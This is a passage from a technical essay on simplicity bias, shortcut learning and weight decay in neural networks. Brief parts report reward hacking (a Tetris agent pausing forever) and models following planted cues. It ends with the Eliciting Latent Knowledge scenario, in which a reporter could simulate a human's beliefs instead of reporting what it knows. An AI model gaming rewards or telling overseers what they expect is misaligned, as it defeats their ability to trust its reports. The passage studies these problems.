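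Availability, meaning the strength of a feature's signal, can lead a model to favor a shortcut even when the shortcut's rule is no simpler. Both features in the artificial data follow the same kind of rule, "check the sign along this direction", so their descriptions are equally long and a penalty on description length would be roughly neutral between them. But if the shortcut's signal is 64 times as strong, a linear model needs a weight only 1/64 as large to get the same output from it, and the L2 penalty on that weight is about 4,000 times smaller. An L2 penalty therefore adds to this kind of shortcut bias because of the signal's scale. Bayat and colleagues also scaled up the background in their cows-and-camels problem, so their result reflects availability at least as much as simplicity.

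Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied where in a network shortcuts cause errors. In one experiment, they added a faint handwritten digit to the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs and matched the digit to the photograph's class in most of the training images. They trained one network on these images alongside another on images with random digits, with some layers shared between the two. By changing which layers were shared, they could estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the extra errors.

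No single part of the network accounted for the shortcut. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the later layers mostly by losing information about the object. Tsoy and Konstantinov take this loss as support for earlier suggestions that simplicity bias or excessive regularisation plays an important role in shortcuts. This is plausible, since both would make a network less likely to keep features it doesn't need, but the evidence is indirect.

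### Activation functions learned for each task

If networks lean towards simple functions because of how people build them, a different design should change which features they learn. Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), tested this by changing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. ReLU is the usual choice. Their method learns a new curve for each task:

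1. Represent the curve by about 50 points, joined by straight lines.
2. Start a small network from random weights and train it with the curve held fixed.
3. Measure the network's loss on held-out examples, and adjust the points to reduce it.
4. Repeat with new random weights and a new division of the data.

Testing on held-out examples favours curves that help the network generalise. The learned curve can then replace ReLU in any later training run.

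To measure complexity, Teney and colleagues use total variation. They take two training examples, move from one to the other in a straight line, and add up every change in the output f along the way, whether up or down:

TV = average over pairs of Σ |f(xₖ₊₁) − f(xₖ)|

Total variation is 1 if the output rises once from 0 to 1, and 4 if it switches between 0 and 1 four times. A path across all the bands of a 5-slab feature therefore scores four times as much as a path across a linear feature, which matches Shah and colleagues' ranking. Total variation also covers the gaps between training examples, which the Dirichlet energy misses.

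Across more than 20 datasets, the value of simplicity depended on the task. In image classification, learned activation functions barely outperformed ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended at a function much like GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had reached a near-optimal design by trial and error, largely on tasks like these.

The result changed when the same images became a regression task, in which the network had to output the class as a single number. The appendix to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* gives these accuracies for networks with four hidden layers, after rounding each output to the nearest class:

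| Images | ReLU | Curve learned on the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

In regression, the more accurate networks tended to have higher total variation, but classification showed no such link. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as records with dates and categories, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and networks with learned curves closed the gap. Low complexity worked best on some of these datasets and much higher complexity on others, so no single preference suited them all.

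Learned curves also nearly eliminated the delay in grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve generalised about ten times faster than ReLU networks. The curves for modular addition looked like sine waves, which suits a task whose answers repeat in a cycle. But some networks with learned curves lost test accuracy when training continued, while ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs.

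To study shortcuts, Teney and colleagues used collages like those of Shah and colleagues, but with all ten classes of digit and photograph. Both halves of each training image indicated the right answer, while in each test image only one half did and the other was random. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 32 units relied on the digits, and its accuracy when only the photograph was informative was no better than the 10% expected by chance. With the rest of the design unchanged, replacing the ReLU with an activation function optimised for photographs raised that accuracy, and using one optimised for digits shifted the network towards the digits.

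The improvement was limited. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a ReLU network trained on images where only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, the networks again relied mainly on the digits, so the benefit depended on stopping early. When house numbers replaced the photographs, the difference between the curves was less clear. Learning a curve that favoured photographs also required held-out collages in which only the photograph indicated the answer, and a designer facing an unknown shortcut lacks that information.

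Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. They accept that simplicity works well on average. Their results are a strong argument against applying one smoothness penalty to every task, but a weaker one against measuring simplicity in bits, because a rule such as addition modulo 27 has high total variation but a short description.

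*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model to learn than others.

### Evidence from language models

In text, the shortcut can be a single word. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, had to find the correct line of argument. Checking for the word "not" was enough to beat chance, and when researchers removed such cues, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. BERT had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, but this did not prevent it from relying on the cues.

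The example fits the opposing view well. Picking one word out of a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, and any procedure for following an argument must take far more. But the comparison is less clear for a model that has already learned a lot about language, because we then count only the bits needed to describe what training must add. If the model already contains a way to represent the meaning of a sentence, pointing to that representation could take only slightly more bits than pointing to a word. BERT is also much smaller than current models, so its failure is weak evidence about them.

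Reward hacking is a related problem, in which a system that learns by trial and error finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. Pausing takes one action, whereas playing well requires a good response to every arrangement of blocks. But a shortcut need not be the shortest one imaginable. The same paper describes an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from less direct clues, such as the name of a women's college.

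The exploits in these cases look simple to a person, but the accounts don't measure how simple they were for the system. The same measurement is missing from the experiments of Yang and colleagues, whose chain-of-thought models followed planted cues until the cues failed. To test the view properly, researchers would have to estimate the description lengths of the exploit and the intended solution for the same model, then vary the difference.

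### Whether a shortcut has to pay for its exceptions

Defenders of Occam's razor reply that a shortcut rarely works every time, and that the list of its exceptions grows with the data. Shah and colleagues mention the task of telling white swans from bears, where colour works for every bear except polar bears. With enough polar bears in the data, a rule based on shape becomes a shorter description than the colour rule plus its exceptions. A later section covers when this happens.

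The reply doesn't apply when the shortcut has no exceptions. In the stars and moons, the digit collages and the slab datasets, the simple feature was right for every training example, so the model needed no extra complexity to handle exceptions. Only the designer's intention or a different test set made the feature a shortcut.

Even when a shortcut has exceptions, training may not penalise them as a bit count would. Shah and colleagues made a dataset in which a linear feature predicted 95% of the labels and each 7-slab feature predicted 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only 94.0% to 94.9% on new examples from the same source. Scrambling the linear feature reduced their test accuracy to about 50%. The networks had fitted most of the training exceptions, but evidently not by learning the slab features, which would also have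 given the right answers on the test data. They probably memorised the exceptions, much as the networks of Bayat and colleagues did when each example carried its own noise.

Here the shortcut lowered the networks' accuracy by about five percentage points even in-distribution. The same networks reached 100% on new examples when the training data lacked the linear feature. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and found no settings that did better, though they caution that this doesn't prove ordinary training can't overcome the bias. Weight decay penalises the weight norm needed to store exceptions to the shortcut, and a network with enough spare inputs and units can apparently store them with little extra norm. The reply is sound for a learner that actually minimises description length, but a network trained with weight decay can keep the shortcut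 and memorise the exceptions.

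## The case that networks already prefer simple functions

The networks of Shah and colleagues learned to rely on the simplest feature even without a penalty on complexity. A third view is that this tendency is the main fact to explain. On this view, networks are already strongly biased towards simple functions by their architecture and by gradient descent, so an explicit penalty adds little, or helps for reasons mostly unrelated to complexity.

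### Random weights and Boolean functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured networks' inbuilt preference for simplicity using functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are 2^128 such functions (about 3 × 10^38). The paper's complexity measure, K, is a Lempel–Ziv count, which works much like a file compressor and gives low scores to strings with repeating patterns and high scores to patternless ones.

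They separated the network's contribution from that of the data in three steps:

1. The prior is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function before any training. They estimated it from 100 million random draws of the weights. It depends on the architecture and the spread of the initial weights, but not on the data.
2. The likelihood is the chance that a function fits the training set. If it is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, it fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. This doesn't depend on the network.
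3. Multiplying the two, level by level of complexity, predicts how complex the trained networks will be.

In an ordinary network, the prior probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. The two cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. A small change in the exponent would upset this balance. If the prior fell only as 2^(−aK), with a below 1, the total probability at level K would be proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 0.8, the functions at a level 50 bits higher would together be about a thousand times as probable.

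To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used tanh units and drew the initial weights from wider bell curves, raising the standard deviation σ_w from 1 to 8. This moves the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime. Some bias remained even at σ_w = 8, where the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of 2^(−128), so each of the simplest would turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws. Most draws therefore gave complex functions, which are far more numerous.

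They then trained networks to get 64 of the 128 inputs right and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. The σ_w = 1 networks usually found a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually found a more complex one. The prior multiplied by the likelihood predicted the complexity of the trained networks well, so little of the result needs to be attributed to gradient descent in this setting.

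In an experiment that bears on explicit penalties, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit and varied the limit. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, the error of the random learner grew steadily, but that of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed. The limit was therefore useful to a learner with no built-in preference for simple functions and nearly redundant for one that had it.

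Results on images were similar, though the networks were too large for the full calculation. Test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose with σ_w and with depth. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank.

Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias but couldn't strengthen it much, so their experiments don't show what a stronger preference would do. With ReLU units, changing σ_w had hardly any effect. The same function also labelled the training and unseen inputs, with no spurious feature to mislead the network. The paper sets out to explain why large networks generalise at all, and it treats how to improve a network that already generalises as a separate question. The choice of λ mostly belongs to that second question.

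### Soft preferences in larger models

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measured language models' preference for simplicity using number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. A sequence's complexity was the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to a sequence fell exponentially with this complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

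GPT-3 could have learned this tendency from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. These generated repetitive binary sequences far more often than irregular ones, and the tendency was even stronger in trained GPT-2 networks. But repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity, and a network that tends to generate simple sequences doesn't necessarily learn simple rules from labelled examples.

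In another test, which did involve learning from labels, they turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, still generalised well. A version of the Occam bound, computed from the compressed size of the trained networks, came close to the measured test error.

The same idea runs through the position paper by Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that designers should keep a very flexible set of functions available and add a "soft inductive bias", meaning a preference for some of them that rules none out. His running example is a polynomial of high degree with the objective

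loss + Σ γ^j·wⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x^10 is penalised 512 times as heavily as an equal coefficient on x. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, and it uses higher powers only when the data require them. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as a 2nd-degree one and an unpenalised 15th-degree one, for every size of dataset and every target he tried.

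This is an explicit penalty, so Wilson's position doesn't support the claim that penalties are useless. It suggests that the form of the penalty matters a great deal. An L2 penalty treats all coefficients alike, and Wilson argues that the corresponding prior is bad for high-degree polynomials because it makes ordinary data very improbable.

Wilson thinks that much of a neural network's preference for simple functions comes from its size. He reports that larger models, once trained, can be compressed into less memory than smaller ones. Why this happens is an open question, but one suggestion is that flat solutions, which tolerate imprecise weights, take up a growing share of the possible weight settings as the number of weights increases. If the trend is general, a small and a large model given the same penalty for complexity will differ in how strongly they prefer simple functions overall.

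### A penalty hidden in the step size

Gradient descent may add a preference of its own, because it moves in finite steps. Take a single weight w with loss L(w) and learning rate α. One step goes to w − αL′. Compare this with moving smoothly down some other loss M for a time α, which ends at about

w − αM′ + (α²/2)·M″M′

The two end at the same place, up to terms in α³, if M′ = L′ + (α/2)·L″L′. The right-hand side is the slope of

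M = L + (α/4)·(L′)²

so finite steps on L behave like smooth descent on L plus a penalty on steep slopes. The learning rate plays the part of λ.

*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* connects this hidden penalty to the Dirichlet energy, the measure of how strongly outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. When training uses one random example at a time, the hidden penalty is

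(α/4n) Σ εᵢ²·‖∇_w f(xᵢ)‖²

where εᵢ is the error of the prediction on example i. The gradient here is with respect to the weights, while the Dirichlet energy uses the gradient with respect to the input. But a small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to a layer's weights, so a network whose output reacts weakly to its weights must also react fairly weakly to its input. The paper proves an inequality of this kind. The ceiling it puts on the energy becomes looser as the weight matrices grow.

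The hidden penalty also weakens as the network fits the data, so it acts mainly early in training. An example with an error of 0.5 contributes 2,500 times as much to the penalty as one with an error of 0.01 and the same gradient.

Dherin and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both led to lower Dirichlet energy and higher test accuracy, although all the networks reached zero training loss. The results fit the theory, but they don't prove that the lower energy caused the better accuracy, because learning rate and batch size also affect many other things.

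Goldblum and colleagues attribute the preference for simple functions much more to the architecture than to the optimiser. They cite work in which researchers drew random weights until a network happened to fit the data, and still got good generalisation without gradient descent. Both sides cite Geiping and colleagues, who trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. Wilson stresses that this worked nearly as well as ordinary training, while Dherin and colleagues stress that matching ordinary training took an explicit penalty much like the optimiser's hidden one. Both readings can be right if the architecture provides most of the preference and the optimiser a smaller part.

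### Fitting random labels with weight decay

If the inbuilt preference does most of the work, removing the explicit penalty should cost little. The classic test is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. These are the test accuracies without random cropping of the images:

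| Network | With weight decay | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Inception without normalisation | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.4% | 50.5% |

Weight decay raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Random cropping, which shows the network varied versions of each photograph, raised Inception's accuracy by about three points.

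Zhang and colleagues then replaced all the labels with random ones. Inception still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only about 10% on new images, which is chance. Inception and the fully connected networks fitted the random labels even with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

The random-label result is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem. Random labels follow no general rule, so no simpler solution would have fitted them equally well. The penalty could have prevented memorisation only by keeping the network from fitting the data. A network that ignores the images has an average loss of ln(10), or about 2.3, so a penalty has this effect only if memorising adds more than 2.3 to the penalty term. This apparently happened with AlexNet, which failed to converge on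 random labels when trained with weight decay. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets the results as a sign that the regularisers were too weak. The accuracies on true labels are better evidence that weight decay at ordinary strengths contributes little on this dataset.

### Weight decay and the effective learning rate

Normalisation gives a further reason to doubt that weight decay limits complexity. A normalised layer's weights can shrink without changing the layer's function, so the layer can memorise even when its squared norm is tiny. Weight decay still affects training, and a short calculation shows why.

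Let r be the norm of the layer's weights. Doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves its sensitivity to a given change in them, so the gradient has size G/r, where G is its size at norm 1. A step of length αG/r turns a vector of length r by an angle of about

αG/r²

The function depends only on the direction of the weights, so the effective learning rate is α/r². Under Adam, which rescales the gradient, it is closer to α/r.

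The gradient is at right angles to the weights, because changing only their length doesn't change the loss. By Pythagoras, each step therefore increases r² by α²G²/r². Without decay the norm keeps growing and learning slows down. Weight decay reduces r² by about 2αλr² per step. The two effects balance when r⁴ = αG²/(2λ), and the angle turned at each step is then

√(2αλ)

*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) gives the same expression. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, or about half a degree. Quadrupling either α or λ doubles the angle, so *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) calls the product αλ the intrinsic learning rate. It also finds that the starting norm stops mattering after on the order of 1/(αλ) steps, or 20,000 in this example.

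If this is how weight decay works, adjusting the learning rate should be able to replace it. *Norm matters* (2018) reports similar accuracy without weight decay when the learning rate is adjusted to match the step sizes of a run with weight decay. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data, and concludes that the effective learning rate explains nearly all of the improvement in generalisation for such networks.

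*FixNorm* (2021) points out two problems. The correction has to copy its step sizes from a run with weight decay, so it isn't an independent method. Results also differ clearly depending on whether decay applies to the final layer, which usually has no normalisation after it. Decay there does limit how large the outputs can become, so some of the ordinary effect of a penalty may remain.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that the penalised objective alone can't explain the benefit of weight decay, and their argument doesn't depend on normalisation. They trained image classifiers with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised objective, but their test errors differed.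 Only large initial learning rates produced the best results.

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from approaching zero while the learning rate is high. The random fluctuations of training then persist, and the researchers conjecture that these act as a penalty on ‖∇_w f‖², the quantity in the hidden penalty above. If they are right, weight decay favours simpler functions indirectly, by prolonging a penalty that would otherwise fade as the errors shrink.

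*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* finds that weight decay has no regularising effect on language models that see their data about once. It lowers their training loss, whereas a limit on capacity could only raise the lowest loss they can reach. The paper concludes that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser in modern deep learning. That may well be true of the image and language models it studied, but it is too broad a claim for small networks trained on modular addition, where weight decay can drive the change from memorising answers to learning the rule.

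Recent work on language models mostly fits this account. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers built around normalisation perform strongly without weight decay. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) compares weight decay with fixing the weight norms after every step. Fixed norms gave the lower final loss under one learning-rate schedule and weight decay did under another, a reversal the paper attributes to the effective learning rate.

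Weight decay can make training more or less stable. D'Angelo and colleagues found that it allowed stable training in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. But *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports that stronger decay led to more frequent loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) with every normalisation method tested. It attributes the spikes to decay continually shrinking the weights until the effective steps become too large.

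### An explicit λ on top of an unknown preference

An idealised case shows what the inbuilt preference means for setting λ. Suppose the network's prior is 2^(−aK), and a designer adds a penalty of λ for each bit of the same complexity K. The negative logarithm of the prior adds a·K·ln 2 to the summed loss, which is (a ln 2/n)·K in the average loss. The total strength of the preference is then

λ + (a ln 2)/n

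For the Boolean networks with a = 1 and 64 training examples, the second term is about 0.011. Adding an explicit λ of 0.001 would raise the total by 9%, while a λ of 0.1 would make it about ten times as large.

For a working image or language model, nobody knows the second term. The usual penalties also sum squared weights instead of counting bits, so the two terms have different units. Depth, activation function, batch size and learning rate can all shift the inbuilt part. The explicit part depends on the training schedule too, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* notes. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over a run, the same λ applies half as much total decay as it would if the rate stayed constant. Two models trained with a weight decay of 0.1 can therefore differ widely in how strongly they favour simple functions, and a model trained with none still favours them to some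 degree.

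## What should be counted: weight size, bits or computing time

People disagree over whether shortcuts are simple partly because they count different things. The rule for modular addition becomes simpler than memorising after far fewer examples when simplicity is measured in bits than when it is measured by weight norm. An L2 penalty can also favour a shortcut just because its signal is strong, even if the shortcut and the general rule take the same number of bits to describe. Computing time gives another ranking, because looking up a stored answer is usually quicker than working it out. One can therefore consistently believe that the general rule takes fewer bits and that the shortcut has a smaller weight norm.

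### Description length depends on the language

The length of a description in bits depends on the language it is written in, even though bits look like the most neutral of these measures. For example, a background detector is extremely short in a language with a one-word command for "is there water in the picture", but the bird recogniser is just as short if the language has a one-word command for "waterbird" instead.

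The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in language U. For any two languages U and V that can express every computation,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. To prove it, write an interpreter for V in U and put it in front of the shortest V program for x. The result is a U program for x, and c is the length of the interpreter. Exchanging the two languages gives the same inequality with another constant, c′.

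When a penalty is used to choose between two solutions, the gap between their lengths matters more than either length alone. By the theorem, applied to both solutions, switching languages changes this gap by at most c + c′. If each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, which would be short for a practical programming language, the gap can change by up to 2,000 bits. The lengths below are the illustrative ones from earlier sections.

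| Comparison | Gap in the first language | Does the theorem rule out a reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising half the addition table, against the rule | about 30,000 bits | Yes |
| Memorising 200 entries, against the rule | 660 bits | No |
| Bird recogniser, against background detector | 460 bits | No |

The theorem implies that, with enough data, no choice of language can keep memorisation competitive, because the list of stored answers eventually grows too long for the constant to offset. This doesn't apply to a background detector that has no exceptions, because the gap stays at 460 bits however many photographs the designer collects. On small problems the constant can be larger than every description involved, and the choice of language then decides the result.

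A designer can choose a language in which the solutions that seem right are short. The penalty then helps mainly because the designer already knew something about the task. This is close to Norton's objection that appeals to simplicity rest on background facts about the subject.

The number of bits a weight takes depends on the code chosen, and a smaller weight can take more bits than a larger one. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues write each weight as a sign, a numerator and a denominator, so 0.1 becomes 1/10 and 0.02234 becomes 1117/50,000. In a simple code of this kind, the sign takes one bit and a whole number with b binary digits takes 2b + 1 bits, so the first weight takes 13 bits and the second takes 57. An L2 penalty ranks them in the opposite order. It squares each weight, which makes the penalty for 0.1 about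 20 times the penalty for 0.02234.

Plain binary digits would give yet another ranking. In binary, 1/8 is 0.001 but the digits of 1/10 go on forever, whereas the fraction code gives both weights the same length. Abudy and colleagues prefer fractions because 1/10 seems simple. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't determine which language to use.

### Information hidden in small weights

The fraction code does close a loophole in L1 and L2. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) illustrates it with Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. One weight can hold the whole text, encoded as ones and zeros that become the digits after the point. The weight is below 1, so its L1 or L2 penalty is at most λ. An L0 penalty counts it as a single weight, whereas the fraction code would count every digit.

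Real weights have limited precision, but Abudy notes that a large network can spread the information over many of them. The thousand coin-flip labels for the cat and dog photographs would need only 63 weights of 16 bits each, all of which could be small.

It is less clear that ordinary training hides information in the last digits of the weights. The small networks of Song and Ye stored less than one bit per parameter, though each weight has many more bits. Gradient descent apparently makes little use of the last digits, which would have to be exactly right. Hidden digits are therefore a sound objection to defining simplicity by weight size, but probably a smaller problem in practice.

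### Rescaling without changing the function

Weight size has another weakness as a definition, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights changes their norm but not the function. Let the incoming weight be a and the outgoing weight b. If a is multiplied by a positive number k and b divided by it, the sum of squares becomes

k²a² + b²/k²

In a network whose function is determined by the product of two weights, a and b, the L2 penalty is a² + b². For a given product, this is smallest when the two terms are equal, where it is 2|ab|. If training with the penalty reaches its optimum, the penalty therefore depends only on ab. So the L2 penalty can still rank functions, even though the weight norm of an arbitrary network is a poor measure of how simple its function is.

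This doesn't fix the L2 penalty in a normalised layer, where the smallest penalty for any function is practically zero and so can't distinguish a simple function from a complicated one.

Sharpness also changes when weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose the loss depends only on the product ab of two weights a and b, and its curvature with respect to that product is 1 at the minimum. The curvature is then b² in the direction of a and a² in the direction of b. With a = b = 1, the total is 2. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the network computes the same function, but the total is about 10,000. Comparing the sharpness of two trained networks is therefore uninformative unless their weights are first rescaled by the same rule.

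Bit counts also change under rescaling. Multiplying one weight by 1.0001 and dividing the other by the same number turns short fractions into long ones. For each of these measures, a function's complexity has to be the lowest score among all the weight settings that compute it, and training may not find the setting with that score.

### Networks that start from a perfect solution

Abudy and colleagues tested whether the measure matters in practice, using six small artificial languages with exact rules:

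- aⁿbⁿ: some number of a's followed by equally many b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ: the same with three letters
- Dyck-1: correctly matched brackets, such as (())()
- Dyck-2: the same with two kinds of bracket
- Nested sums: formulas such as ((1+1)+(1+1))
- Toy English: sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability to each possible next symbol. For every language, the researchers started with a "golden" network whose probabilities were exactly right, continued training it under different penalties, and checked whether the probabilities stayed right. A suitable objective should keep the golden network or replace it with one that is equally good. Starting from a correct network tests the objective separately from the difficulty of finding such a network.

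The bit-counting objective is the total description length. The network's part of it covers the units, connections and activation functions as well as the weights. That part changes in jumps, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. The algorithm keeps a population of networks, changes them at random and retains those with the best penalised scores. For comparison, they ran the same search with L1, with L2 and with no penalty. In the runs with no penalty, they capped each network at three times the golden network's description length to stop it growing without limit.

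The table gives the difference between the final network's loss and the best possible loss, as a percentage of the best possible loss. The test set contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its probability. In each cell, the first number comes from a search that could change the architecture and the second from one that could change only weights and biases.

| Language | Bit-counting | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
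| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

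When the architecture could change, the Dyck-1 gap was 0.1% with bit-counting, 7.5% with L1, 10.7% with L2 and 15.1% with no penalty. The golden network for Dyck-1 takes 113 bits to describe. The network the search selected under L2 fitted the training strings 65 bits better, but took 1,027 more bits to describe. Its extra parts had fitted accidents of the training sample, and the L2 penalty on them was evidently too small.

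On the three simplest languages, the gaps nearly vanished when only weights and biases could change. The golden networks for these languages take only 113 to 241 bits to describe, so a fixed architecture presumably leaves little room to memorize accidental patterns in the training data. Much of bit-counting's advantage here must therefore have come from controlling the size of the network. On the other three languages, whose golden networks take 579 to 967 bits, L2 still left gaps of 5.1% to 39.3%.

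Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent with L1, L2 and no penalty on the three simplest languages. On Dyck-1, the gap was 0.8% at the start and ended at 1.0% with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The penalised networks also fitted the training strings worse than the golden network did, which suggests that the penalty was too strong, not that the networks had memorised the strings. These runs used λ = 1, and a weaker penalty would probably have done less damage. The runs show that L1 and L2 can pull a network away from exact weights, but not how well either penalty works at its best setting.

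There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The golden network for Dyck-1 came from an earlier search under the bit-counting objective, so it was already close to that objective's optimum. The search could also use special activation functions taken from the golden networks, so the description language already contained useful parts of the answer. However, the researchers built the golden networks for nested sums and toy English by hand, and bit-counting still left the smallest gaps on those tasks while cutting the descriptions by more than half.

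Bit-counting also led to mistakes. For Dyck-2, it selected a 327-bit network with a gap of 2.0%, although the weights-only search had found a 490-bit network that fitted the training strings exactly as well as the golden one. The selected network was 163 bits shorter and its fit was only about 9 bits worse, so it was better by this count. If the difference in fit grew in proportion to the data, the 490-bit network would score better only with nearly 20 times as many strings. In toy English, the selected network gave zero probability to at least one valid next symbol.

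These results are good evidence that bits are a better measure than weight size for tiny networks learning exact rules. However, the shortcut in these experiments was fitting the accidents of a sample, and the languages contained no spurious feature. A genetic search over networks of a few hundred bits is also very different from training billions of weights. Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights give a bit count that gradient descent can minimize, but the count is only approximate.

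### Short programs and fast programs

A description length takes no account of how long a program runs. A speed prior does, by giving more prior probability to programs that finish sooner. In one simple form, a program with a length of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t. Taking minus the logarithm in base 2 turns this into a penalty of

ℓ + log₂ t

Doubling the running time then increases the penalty by as much as one extra bit of program. A harsher penalty adds μ bits for every step, which gives ℓ + μt.

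The two versions can rank a memorised table and a rule differently. Half the addition table modulo 97 takes about 31,000 bits to store, while the rule takes 660. Suppose that looking up an answer takes one step and applying the rule takes 200. Under the logarithmic version, the penalty is about 668 bits for the rule and 31,000 for the table. Under the version that adds μ bits per step, the table has the lower penalty once μ is above about 150. A strong enough penalty on computing time can therefore favour memorisation even when the rule is much shorter.

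Most networks do the same amount of computation for every input, so a designer who wants to penalise computing time needs something that can vary, such as the number of layers a network uses or the amount of reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

### An honest reporter and a simulated human

Penalties on length and on time play a large part in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though a person watching the footage couldn't detect it.

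The designer therefore trains a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers, and only for cases in which they can be sure of the truth. At least two reporters would get all these answers right:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
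- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage, and says that.

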